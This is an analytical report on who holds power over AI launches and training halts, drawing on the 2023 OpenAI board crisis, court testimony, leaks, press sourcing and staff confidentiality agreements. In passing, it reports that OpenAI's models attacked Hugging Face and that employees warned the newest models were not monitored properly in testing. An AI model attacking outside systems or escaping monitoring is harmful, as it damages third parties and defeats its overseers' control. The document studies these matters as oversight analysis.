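On 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). They also removed Brockman from the board. Their public statement the next day gave little explanation beyond the finding that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Runtime, *Microsoft doubles down on Sam Altman*). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive,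 testified that he had not known about the decision beforehand, according to Courthouse News.

### Five days in November

The American Bazaar reports that Microsoft had a plan to absorb OpenAI's leaders and much of its staff within 24 hours. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that the company's destruction would be consistent with its mission. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, but Sutskever said the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

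On the night of 19 November the board stood by its decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. By then Murati was working to bring Altman back. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours, and in one she told him that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". On 20 November Meyer (2023) wrote in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* that Altman and Brockman "now work for Microsoft", which was out of date two days later.

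More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft. Murati was the first signatory, and Sutskever signed too. He had signed Altman's dismissal four days earlier and now thought that OpenAI would otherwise collapse.

The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered to hire everyone. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reports that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, estimated in a text that paying employees for their equity under this offer would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. That is about twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. According to press reports at the time, a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion was also pending, which gave them a more immediate reason to want stability. How many of them signed for the money is unknown. Sutskever testified that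 losing his own equity, worth about $4 billion on Lightcap's figures, didn't concern him.

Four directors remained after the dismissals, so after Sutskever changed his mind, three of the four still favoured keeping Altman out. No rule forced those three to give way, but they agreed to a deal. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* cites an exhibit showing that on 21 November Altman was consulting Microsoft's executives by text about a new board. He proposed Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo as directors, and himself as chief executive without a board seat. The next day, *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023) reported that Altman was back, that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had lost their seats, and that Altman faced an internal investigation.

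| Act | Map entry it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four directors sign the dismissal | The board can remove the chief executive | Formal right confirmed |
| The board appoints Murati, then Shear | The board can appoint a successor | Formal right confirmed, but neither could hold the company together |
| Staff threaten to leave | The board's decision will hold | Refuted within five days |
| Microsoft offers jobs to all staff | An investor without a vote can't affect who runs OpenAI | Refuted |
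| Microsoft's executives comment on candidates for the board | Microsoft can veto a director | Not confirmed |
| Three directors who still have a majority make a deal | Only directors can change the board | Confirmed on paper, under heavy pressure |

The evidence on Microsoft's veto is mixed, so that entry stays open. Nadella objected to two candidates with ties to competitors, and neither appears among the directors who joined. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called Summers "too risky a proposition", but Summers joined anyway. Nadella testified that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored his suggestions.

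Microsoft also had leverage that went untested during the crisis. It supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models, and withdrawing them could have halted training. Nadella testified that Microsoft had diverted scarce computing from its own AI teams to supply OpenAI, according to GeekWire. Unlike the job offer, a threat to withdraw the computers isn't well documented, so the map should list this power as plausible but unused.

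### The Deployment Safety Board

The trial also revealed information about an older safety body, the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft jointly ran to review models before launch. Three of the six incidents that McCauley agreed had contributed to the dismissal involved that safety board.

| Launch | Evidence | Did anyone seek approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Three enhancements to GPT-4, winter 2022 | Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved all three, and Toner later learned that it had approved one | For at least one |
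| GPT-4 test in India | Microsoft deployed the model before the safety board had reviewed it, and Altman didn't tell the directors | Not in time |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Murati testified that Altman wrongly told her the legal department had exempted it from review | Disputed |

The first row rests on McCauley's deposition and on *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The second row rests on TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), which reports the testimony of Rosie Campbell, a former employee. Campbell said that Microsoft had deployed the model through its Bing search engine, that the model itself posed no huge risk, and that the precedent worried her.

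The India test is the most important evidence about who could launch a model, because it showed that Microsoft could release an OpenAI model to users by itself. For GPT-4, then, both companies had the power to launch. The safety board may have had a formal right of approval, but it evidently could not hold a launch until it had finished its review. The test is weak evidence of what Microsoft would have done after an explicit refusal, because it was low-risk and nobody is known to have refused.

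*Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports Murati's sworn statement that Altman had lied about the legal department's view on GPT-4 Turbo. Accounts conflict on whether the model skipped safety board review. Musk's lawyer asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released it without one, while TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety* says Murati made sure it went through the board. Sutskever, who had put the episode in his memo, testified that he didn't know. TokenFeed is a weak source and a lawyer's hypothetical isn't evidence, so the entry should read "unknown" until somebody checks the transcript of Murati's testimony. If TokenFeed is right, the chief technology officer could send a model to review even after the chief executive had said it needed none, a power that no framework mentions.

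The three accounts against Altman on this point share one origin, Murati. McCauley testified that the directors "saw screenshots to that effect", and all the screenshots in the section of Sutskever's memo on this point came from Murati. Of the three, only Murati heard first-hand what Altman told her.

McCauley's answers also need care because the lawyer described each incident, using words such as "misrepresentation", and McCauley mostly replied "yes". Her testimony is good evidence that these incidents influenced her vote, but the descriptions are the lawyer's.

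### How good the court evidence is

Cross-examination produced some of the most reliable testimony in the case, because it made witnesses concede facts that hurt their own side. *Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) reports that Toner acknowledged the board had not let Altman or Brockman give their account, had not pulled their personnel files and had taken no input from Microsoft or other investors. Lawyers also used earlier depositions to test later answers. At trial, Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who is close to Musk, recalled messages that she had not recalled in her deposition, and said she had since reviewed the documents many times.

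The exhibits are better still for establishing the order of events, because people wrote the texts and emails in November 2023, before anyone knew the outcome. They were also easy to get, since the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) required lawyers to make each day's admitted exhibits public by 3 p.m.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote a second-hand account of the dismissal on 19 November, which deserves less weight than the directors' testimony on why they voted as they did. Scott wasn't on OpenAI's board, and he offered the account as Microsoft's "best understanding". His email, reproduced in part by Internal Tech Emails (2026) in *The fate of civilization is at stake*, traced the dispute to Sutskever's growing conflict with Altman. *Why Sam Altman was fired*, a news summary of the email, says the fight was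 about who got the computer chips. If so, it was partly about who controlled training, which is relevant to this map. Directors have described a pattern of dishonesty and resistance to oversight. A quarrel over chips could well have shaped Sutskever's own view, however.

The most obvious weakness of the testimony is that witnesses were recalling events well after they happened. Sutskever answered many questions, including who had asked for the memo and what was said, with some version of "I don't remember". Another weakness is that Musk and Sutskever both had interests at stake. Musk owned a competitor, and Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI that had grown in value since he left. Sutskever's lawyer told him not to say how much the stake was worth, and Sutskever believed OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

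Lawyers also choose what goes into a court record to suit their own purposes. Sutskever wrote a second memo, about Brockman, which Musk's side had not received by the time of the deposition. His lawyer said they had never asked for it. According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, Musk's team used the dismissal mainly to argue that even OpenAI's board didn't trust Altman. Lawyers making that argument ask who lied and have little reason to ask who could have stopped a training run.

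In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California barred the findings of WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated the dismissal for OpenAI, and the California and Delaware attorneys general's decisions on the company's restructuring. She also excluded a *Wall Street Journal* article about the dismissal, even where a witness quoted it, because it was hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. She allowed testimony about an *Economist* article that Toner and McCauley had written. These rules protect a jury, and an analyst doesn't have to follow them. The agreement between OpenAI and California, which the jury never saw, is still one of the best sources on the Safety and Security Committee.

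Court filings also vary in quality, and a complaint contains only one party's allegations. In his complaint, reprinted in HackerNoon's *Microsoft's shadow looms over OpenAI* (2024), Musk alleges that Altman and Microsoft forced a majority of the board to resign and replaced them with "compliant allies". The text messages support the allegation that Microsoft was involved, but Smith objected to Summers without success and D'Angelo stayed on the board, which fits badly with the complaint's word "handpicked".

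On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge adopted its advisory verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The case ended before jurors could weigh the merits (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*), so the verdict does not show that Altman was honest or that the directors were wrong. The judge said that substantial evidence supported the finding (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026), but she meant the evidence on timing. Musk vowed to appeal.

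### What the reversal shows about who holds power

Staff and investors reversed the board's decision together, but neither could have done it alone. Employees needed an employer that would take them as a group, and Microsoft had little to gain from an offer to hire them unless they accepted. Their victory was also incomplete, because Altman returned without a board seat and accepted an investigation, and D'Angelo, one of the four directors who had dismissed him, stayed on the board. Many people concluded that staff and investors hold the real veto at OpenAI, but the 750 employees who agreed about who should run the company might not agree about launching a particular model.

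Others blame the board's poor execution. Nadella called its handling "amateur city", and Sutskever said the process was rushed because the directors lacked experience. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, said the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". The directors had made her interim chief executive without securing her public support, and Toner testified that Murati then waited "to see which way the wind would blow". Altman said he had warned the directors that a blog post was a terrible way to announce the decision (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*).

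Altman's return doesn't show whether the board failed because of his power over the company or because it handled the removal badly, since either could explain it. The two explanations also overlap. The directors worked in secret partly because Sutskever expected Altman to shut the discussions down, and the secrecy prevented them from checking Murati's stories, preparing staff or warning Microsoft. Some of the bad execution therefore resulted from Altman's power. My guess is that a better-prepared board would have had a fair chance of winning, mainly because a committed interim chief executive could have given staff a reason to wait. But it would still have faced employees with billions of dollars at stake and a rich company willing to hire them.

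A more sceptical view is that the episode shows nothing about ordinary safety halts. Nobody ordered a training run to stop in November 2023. According to Parameter, Sutskever told the directors that Altman's conduct was "not conducive" to developing safe AI, but they were deciding whether to remove him, not whether to halt a model. A delayed launch costs a company some weeks of revenue and rarely makes anyone resign, so a board that lost a fight over its chief executive could still win one over a launch. Zico Kolter's testimony about the Safety and Security Committee's two requests for a delay is more direct evidence on that question.

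I think the sceptics are right about most halts, but not the hardest ones. If a chief executive refuses an order to stop, the board's last resort is to dismiss them, and the directors now know what happened when OpenAI's board last tried that. So they may ask for a delay even when they could order one. Kolter's word "requested" would fit that, but it would fit ordinary politeness equally well.

### What changed afterwards

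The replacement board reinstated Altman as a director in 2024. When Nadella testified in May 2026, D'Angelo was the only one of the four signatories still on the board of what is now the OpenAI Foundation. The board also included Altman and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested in the 2023 texts. Summers had resigned in November 2025. Microsoft still had no seat, and Nadella has said publicly that it didn't want one.

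The restructuring of October 2025 and the agreement with California changed the formal rules, so the 2023 entries should be rechecked before they are reused. The right to dismiss the chief executive can stay at high confidence. Confidence that a dismissal would hold is low for November 2023, and unknown for today because the investors, staff and directors have all changed.

Press reporting from the period is fairly consistent with the sworn evidence. Isaac (2024) reported in March of that year that Murati had taken concerns about Altman to the board in the weeks before the dismissal, and Toner's testimony two years later confirmed that Murati's concerns had mattered. The main gap in the public evidence is what WilmerHale's investigation found. Zilis testified that she was troubled because the firm had not told the public what really happened, and the judge's order kept the firm's findings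 out of the trial.

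## Using leaks, departing staff and anonymous-source reporting

Most disputes inside AI companies never reach a court. Outsiders hear of them from reporters citing anonymous sources, from people who quit, and occasionally from leaked documents. This is often the earliest evidence that anyone contested a decision, but its quality varies widely, so an analyst needs to know how a claim gets from a company's staff into print.

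### What newsrooms require

A reporter who cites an unnamed source knows who it is, and according to the News Literacy Project's *Evaluating unnamed sources in news reports*, at least one editor usually does too.

The table uses the rules published by the Associated Press (2024), the Financial Times (*FT Editorial Code of Practice*, 2024) and Reuters (*Standards & Values*). Its New York Times row relies on accounts of the newspaper's 2016 policy from Poynter (2016) and iMediaEthics (*New Anonymous Source Policy at New York Times to help protect 'Integrity'*), and on a guideline quoted in the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices*.

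| Newsroom | When it allows an unnamed source | How many sources | Who must know or approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | The information matters to markets or the public and isn't available on the record | Preferably two or more; one only in exceptional cases, with direct knowledge | Special authorisation for a single source; a supervisor can ask for the name |
| Associated Press | Vital information, not opinion, that is available no other way | More than one, with rare exceptions | A news manager, who must know the name |
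| New York Times | Newsworthy, credible information that it can't report another way | Ideally corroboration, or a source with first-hand knowledge | An editor must know the name; top editors approve stories that depend on the source |
| Financial Times | No separate test | At least two for contentious allegations | The editor of the day approves exceptions |

These rules make outright invention unlikely, but they do less to catch a sincere source who is wrong about who made a decision. An editor can check that a source works at OpenAI, but would usually need a document or a second participant to find out whether a committee voted or only advised.

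Two sources may also have got their information from the same place. The Associated Press's rules ask for "more than one source", while its standards editor, in *When is it ok to use anonymous sources*, asks for more than one "independent" source. Only the second wording rules out two people who heard the same announcement.

The unnamed source may even be speaking for the company. An older Reuters handbook allows a story to rest solely on an official spokesperson speaking on background, meaning without being named. So an anonymous account of a careful safety review could come from the press office.

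The phrase "declined to comment" is also easy to misread. Reuters reporters sometimes hear one thing on the record and the opposite in private from the same person. Under the older handbook, they should then write that the company, not the person, declined to comment. A company's refusal to comment therefore doesn't show that its executives kept quiet. The Associated Press bars its reporters from writing that a person declined to comment if they are already quoting that person anonymously, so anyone it names as declining probably isn't the anonymous source.

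### Six steps for the reader

1. Find the first report. Later versions usually credit it, and the Associated Press requires its own staff to do so and to repeat how the original outlet described its source.
2. Read the attribution for how the source knows. In a 2010 memo printed in Gawker's *New York Times Warns Newsroom on Anonymous Sources*, the paper's standards editor told reporters to ask, "Was he at the meeting?" A person who "attended the meeting" has answered that question, but "a person familiar with the matter" hasn't. Reuters warned that labels such as "industry sources" can imply second-hand knowledge.
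3. Separate documents the reporter saw from conversations that people described. Somebody who "read the board minutes" may still have summarised them badly.
4. Look for the company's exact words, not a summary of its denial.
5. Count independent origins, as with any other source.
6. Date the claim by when the event happened. Publication may come weeks later.

### Whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team

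In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. Dent (2026) signalled doubt with the word "reportedly" in the headline, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, and the Hungarian site PCWPlus attributed the claim to the newspaper's sources in *Állítólag újabb biztonsági csapatot oszlatott fel az OpenAI*.

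The doubt soon disappeared from the coverage. Fischer (2026), in *OpenAI desmancha equipe responsável por "conter" rebelião de IAs*, stated the disbanding as fact in both headline and summary. So did the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. The OECD warns that these entries don't represent its official views, but a footnote citing one would still look like support from an intergovernmental body.

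Two more versions, Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* and Constantin's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), name the Financial Times as their source. None of the six versions shows any sign of another origin, so an analyst should count them as one report. Under its own code, the Financial Times probably had at least two sources, but they could have been repeating what managers told staff.

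People who repeat a claim of this kind tend to drop its attribution without adding any detail. Another sign is that nobody who reported or repeated it has asked the company about it. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, admitted that it should have sought comment first.

OpenAI replied to The Next Web on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web added this reply. The article below the reply still opened by saying that OpenAI had shut the team down, so a reader who quoted only the body would have missed the dispute.

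Both sides accept that the work continues and that senior people divide it by subject. They disagree about whether a team called Preparedness still exists. The spokesperson didn't name its head or members, or say that the research leaders belong to it. Naming the head would have been an easy way to settle the matter, so the omission slightly favours the newspaper.

However, OpenAI doesn't deny every story of this kind. In February it confirmed that it had reassigned the members of its mission alignment team, as *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported after Platformer broke the news. The August denial therefore deserves some weight. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI spread the team's work across other groups and objects to calling this a disbanding, but this is inferred from the wording of one statement.

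| Possible entry | Evidence | What to put on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Research leaders for three risk areas report to the head of safety | OpenAI's statement; the Financial Times also describes a division by subject | Receive information, high confidence, 18 August 2026 |
| Preparedness exists as a separate team | The two accounts conflict | Unknown since the end of July |
| The head of Preparedness may propose changes to the safety framework | OpenAI's governance document of May 2026 | High confidence in the right; unknown whether anyone holds the post |
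| The head of safety can block a launch or halt a run | None from either side | No entry |

Dates also matter in this dispute. Calcalist put the decision "just days" after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and Constantin put it "weeks" after the attack. Both can be right because they count from different events. The timing makes the change look like a reaction to the incident, but Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, had reported on 11 July that OpenAI was merging safety with research under a new vice-president. The end of the Preparedness team, if it did end, may have been a later step in that merger. An analyst shouldn't record a motive based only on the order of events.

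### People who quit

Former employees who make statements under their own names put their reputations at risk, and an analyst can find out what jobs they held. Their jobs limited what they could see, and agreements with their former employer may limit what they can say.

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, until May 2024. After resigning, Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". This is first-hand evidence that the team didn't control the computing power it needed, though Leike didn't say who did. Leike's better-known line, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", was a judgement about priorities. Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had "a lot more to do", but didn't address who allocated computing power. A map of decision rights for May 2024 can therefore record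 that somebody above the safety researchers decided their share of computing power, but not who.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The Center for AI Safety reported that month that Coxon had warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The job gave Coxon an inside view of Anthropic but not of OpenAI. The extinction warning is a forecast and the charge of irresponsibility is a moral judgement, and neither identifies anyone who could have stopped a model. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate, not a company position, of more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, while judging current models low-risk. People who share much of Coxon's worry can therefore disagree about whether to stay. Coxon's resignation doesn't help show who can stop a training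 run or launch at Anthropic unless a fuller account describes a decision.

David Robinson had the most useful position of the three. Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and had quit by early October 2026, calling the company's culture "broken". Somebody in that job could plausibly see which test results reached the final text, who had to approve it, and whether it was finished before leadership decided to launch, but calling the culture "broken" doesn't reveal any of this. Digital Market Reports (October 2026) reported OpenAI's reply that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. If it does slow down, somebody has the power to order that, but OpenAI didn't identify who. Robinson's statement is therefore a reason to request an interview, but not yet to change an entry.

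Even a well-placed employee may not know who decides. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was never really clear what the company had promised or who was working on it. If that was typical, the fact that a former employee never heard of a veto is only weak evidence that none existed. A first-hand account of someone using a veto is much stronger evidence that there was one.

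### Leaked documents

An analyst must establish whether a leaked document is genuine, and then whether its author could commit the company to anything. In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published an internal Google memo arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open-source AI. SemiAnalysis said that it had verified the text and that the memo was one employee's opinion. That July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Verge that the memo was real but that he disagreed with its conclusions.

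The memo recommended that Google publish the weights of some small models, and in February 2024 Google released small open-weight models called Gemma. This doesn't show that the memo influenced the launch decision, because many people were making the same argument and Google might have released the models anyway. The memo establishes only one thing about Google's control chain, which is that an engineer could circulate a recommendation. Evidence of who approved Gemma would have to come from other sources.

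The analyst should note the position of a leaked text's author, the recipients and the date, and look for signs that it is a draft or an extract. The sender of an email announcing that a training run will stop may only have been passing on somebody else's order. The leaker's purpose also matters, since a person who wants to embarrass an executive can release the message in which that executive ignored a warning and withhold the one in which they acted on it. The Associated Press requires its reporters to describe, as far as possible, how they obtained any document on which a story depends. When a reporter leaves this out, the analyst should be more cautious about what might be missing.

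### Roles, powers and old structures

Reporters and spokespeople often describe a job in words that suggest the power to decide. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets its Safety Advisory Group only recommend safeguards. That same month, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the group had been working under Sandhini Agarwal for two months, and that Agarwal's work included "all of the evaluation calls" about which protections were necessary. The map should take Agarwal's role from the spokesperson and the group's power from the framework.

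This mistake usually comes with verbs such as "heads", "oversees" or "is in charge of", and no example of a disagreement. The analyst can test the description by asking what would happen if the chief executive wanted the opposite. If no source answers that, the analyst should record the role on the map and leave the power blank.

Outdated descriptions of a company's structure are harder to notice because they were once true. In 2024, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI had moved Aleksander Mądry, who set up the Preparedness team, to another research role. Johannes Heidecke was head of safety until the reorganisation of July 2026, and by August Jain held that title. A profile from any of those periods could still appear in a search today and describe its subject's role in the present tense.

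An analyst should check each named officer against the company's latest statement. An officer who has since left, or a team that no longer appears in newer documents, suggests that the source describes an old structure. Accounts from former employees can also be out of date, because interviewers may quote them years later about how the company "works". The analyst should date a former employee's account on the map to their last day at the company, even if the interview is recent.

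## Allowing for confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements

Many people who know how a developer makes decisions have signed contracts that limit what they can say about it. These contracts affect who speaks publicly and how much an analyst can learn from others' silence.

### What each term silences

| Term | What it keeps out of public view | What a person can still say |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality duty, often signed on joining | Events inside the company, such as a committee's vote or who ordered a halt | Opinions based on public facts |
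| Non-disparagement clause, often signed on leaving | Criticism, even if it rests on public facts | Praise |
| Clause that keeps the agreement itself secret | The fact that the person signed anything | Anything the other terms allow |
| Threat to vested equity (shares the person has already earned) | Nothing directly, but it makes breaking the other terms expensive | The same as before, at a higher risk |
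| Settlement with mutual terms | Often both sides' accounts of a dispute | Whatever the two sides agreed |

An engineer who reveals that a safety committee voted against a launch breaks a confidentiality duty, while one who calls the committee a rubber stamp after reading the company's published framework may break a non-disparagement clause. Most of the information needed to work out who can stop a training run or a launch is confidential, like the committee's vote, so a company can drop its non-disparagement clauses and still keep hidden who has that power.

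A former OpenAI employee who had moved to the evaluator METR argued much the same in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the LessWrong forum. The commenter added that informal pressure also keeps researchers quiet, because a company can become less willing to collaborate or make life harder for a critic's colleagues. Some researchers prefer to be seen as neutral experts.

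### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best-documented case is OpenAI's. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), published on 17 May 2024, described the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. The agreement barred them from criticising the company for life, and they broke it if they even acknowledged that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the terms after signing, could lose all their vested equity, often worth millions of dollars.

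Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement and expected to lose equity that he estimated at 85% or more of his family's net worth. He kept the right to criticise OpenAI but was still bound by the confidentiality duty he had accepted on joining.

The effect was visible a month later, when Kokotajlo and other current and former staff went public with their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the coverage, that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Two years later, Rosie Campbell's testimony about the GPT-4 test in India supported the complaint. An analyst who dismissed the 2024 complaint as vague would have missed a real bypass of the review.

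Altman apologised the day after Piper's article, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published internal documents that made this hard to accept. They included:

- a separation letter, signed by the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, that gave leavers 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested shares;
- the exit agreement itself, signed by the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap;
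- incorporation papers for the company that handled staff equity, signed by Altman in April 2023, with several passages that let OpenAI cancel a former employee's equity or block its sale.

In two cases, OpenAI gave people seven days to sign. It told one former employee who sought legal advice that it would exclude people who didn't sign from future share sales, which would have made their equity nearly worthless without formally taking it away. Kwon told staff that the clawback provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier.

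The signatures show that these executives had formal responsibility for the terms, but they don't prove that Altman read them. Executives sign long documents that lawyers prepare, so a signature doesn't prove that the signer had or lacked effective authority.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported on 23 May that OpenAI was releasing most former employees from these clauses, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Mutual clauses tend to come from negotiated departures, so the exception probably covered some of the people closest to a dispute.

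It is harder to say how many people remained bound. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, of whom only five had publicly reported being released. It proposed that anyone free to speak should say so, which would make the silence of the others better evidence that they were still bound. But the journalist who broke the story was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone who signed after 2019, apart from people with mutual agreements, such as Ilya Sutskever. One released employee kept quiet at first because the email lifted the ban on criticism without clearly lifting the ban on mentioning the agreement. The journalist's view is more persuasive because it rests on contact with many former employees, whereas the count of five includes only people who chose to announce their release.

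In July 2024, a lawyer for "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI's agreements with its staff. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) reports allegations that the agreements barred staff from telling the SEC about securities violations and made them give up any whistleblower award. An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding such reports. These are the whistleblowers' allegations, not SEC findings.

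Senator Chuck Grassley followed up in August by asking OpenAI how many requests it had received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had allowed each disclosure (Grassley, 2024). A full answer would show who inside the company controls what officials learn, a power that no safety framework lists.

### What Anthropic said about its own agreements

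Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded to the same controversy by saying that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity. But it had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, and had been removing them since 1 June 2024. McCandlish wrote that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about this.

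A critic replied that the agreements they had seen were clear and forbade any mention of the clause. McCandlish then clarified that everyone could now disclose having signed, whatever the agreement said, but that Anthropic would keep honouring its own obligations, including mutual ones. So people who left Anthropic could also be bound, though they didn't face the threat to their shares that people leaving OpenAI did. An analyst shouldn't assume that either company's terms apply at a third developer. The entry should be "unknown" until a contract or a company statement is available.

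### What the law protects

Since January 2026, SB 53 has barred frontier developers in California from using contracts or policies to stop employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents from reporting dangers, and from retaliating when they do. The protection applies when these employees have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem, but the act does not list journalists or outside researchers.

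Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports at least quarterly with their officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This adds to the map the directors' right to receive some safety complaints without relying on the executives concerned to pass them on. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised, aggregated information about employees' reports every year. Outsiders may learn from it how many reports there were, but not who overruled whom.

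Federal protection is only a proposal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let employees warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers about AI dangers, and would give those who suffered retaliation their jobs back and double back pay. As of its last update in June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* showed the bill still in the Senate committee that received it in May 2025. Senator Chuck Grassley's office argues that the bill is necessary because companies allegedly use restrictive agreements that discourage staff from making disclosures to the government.

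The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects former as well as current workers, doesn't allow contracts to waive that protection, and covers public disclosure in some cases, such as when the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. The AI Act extends the directive to people who report breaches of the act. This could help staff at a developer's European offices, but someone employed in San Francisco under a Californian contract would have trouble relying on it.

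The limits of these rules became clear in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The researchers say the company punished them for being outspoken (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply to the researchers' warning that safety staff will now be afraid to raise concerns.

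According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at the nonprofit Redwood Research. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Even if they had discussed a catastrophic danger with him, SB 53 might not have protected them, because he worked for neither OpenAI nor a government.

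Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Altman on 29 October and asked for answers by 13 November. They wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. OpenAI could decline to answer because a letter from members of Congress isn't a subpoena.

The lawmakers also cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly in testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. If that is accurate, the warning reached people who had the power to slow the tests and chose not to. The letter adds no independent support for the story, so the letter and the report count as one source.

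### Why public accounts don't measure opinion

An invented example shows how much these restrictions can distort the public record. Suppose that 100 people leave a developer and 20 of them have serious concerns about how it makes decisions. In the first case, exit terms discourage criticism, so only 2 of those 20 speak publicly, along with 4 of the other 80. In the second case, the 20 with concerns are free to talk, and 10 of them do.

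| | Concerned leavers who speak | Others who speak | Critical share of public accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit terms discourage criticism | 2 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Concerned leavers are free | 10 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 10 of 14 (71%) |

The true share of concerned leavers is 20% in both cases. The critical share was higher than that both times, and it more than doubled only because more of the concerned people spoke.

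Public accounts can also understate discontent, because non-disparagement clauses don't restrict praise. If 20% of the contented leavers gave positive interviews while the exit terms still discouraged criticism, only 2 of 18 public accounts, or 11%, would be critical. The odds that a public account is critical equal the odds that a leaver is critical, multiplied by the ratio of critical leavers' speaking rate to contented leavers' speaking rate. Nobody knows that ratio for a real company, so nobody can infer from the tone of the coverage what former staff think.

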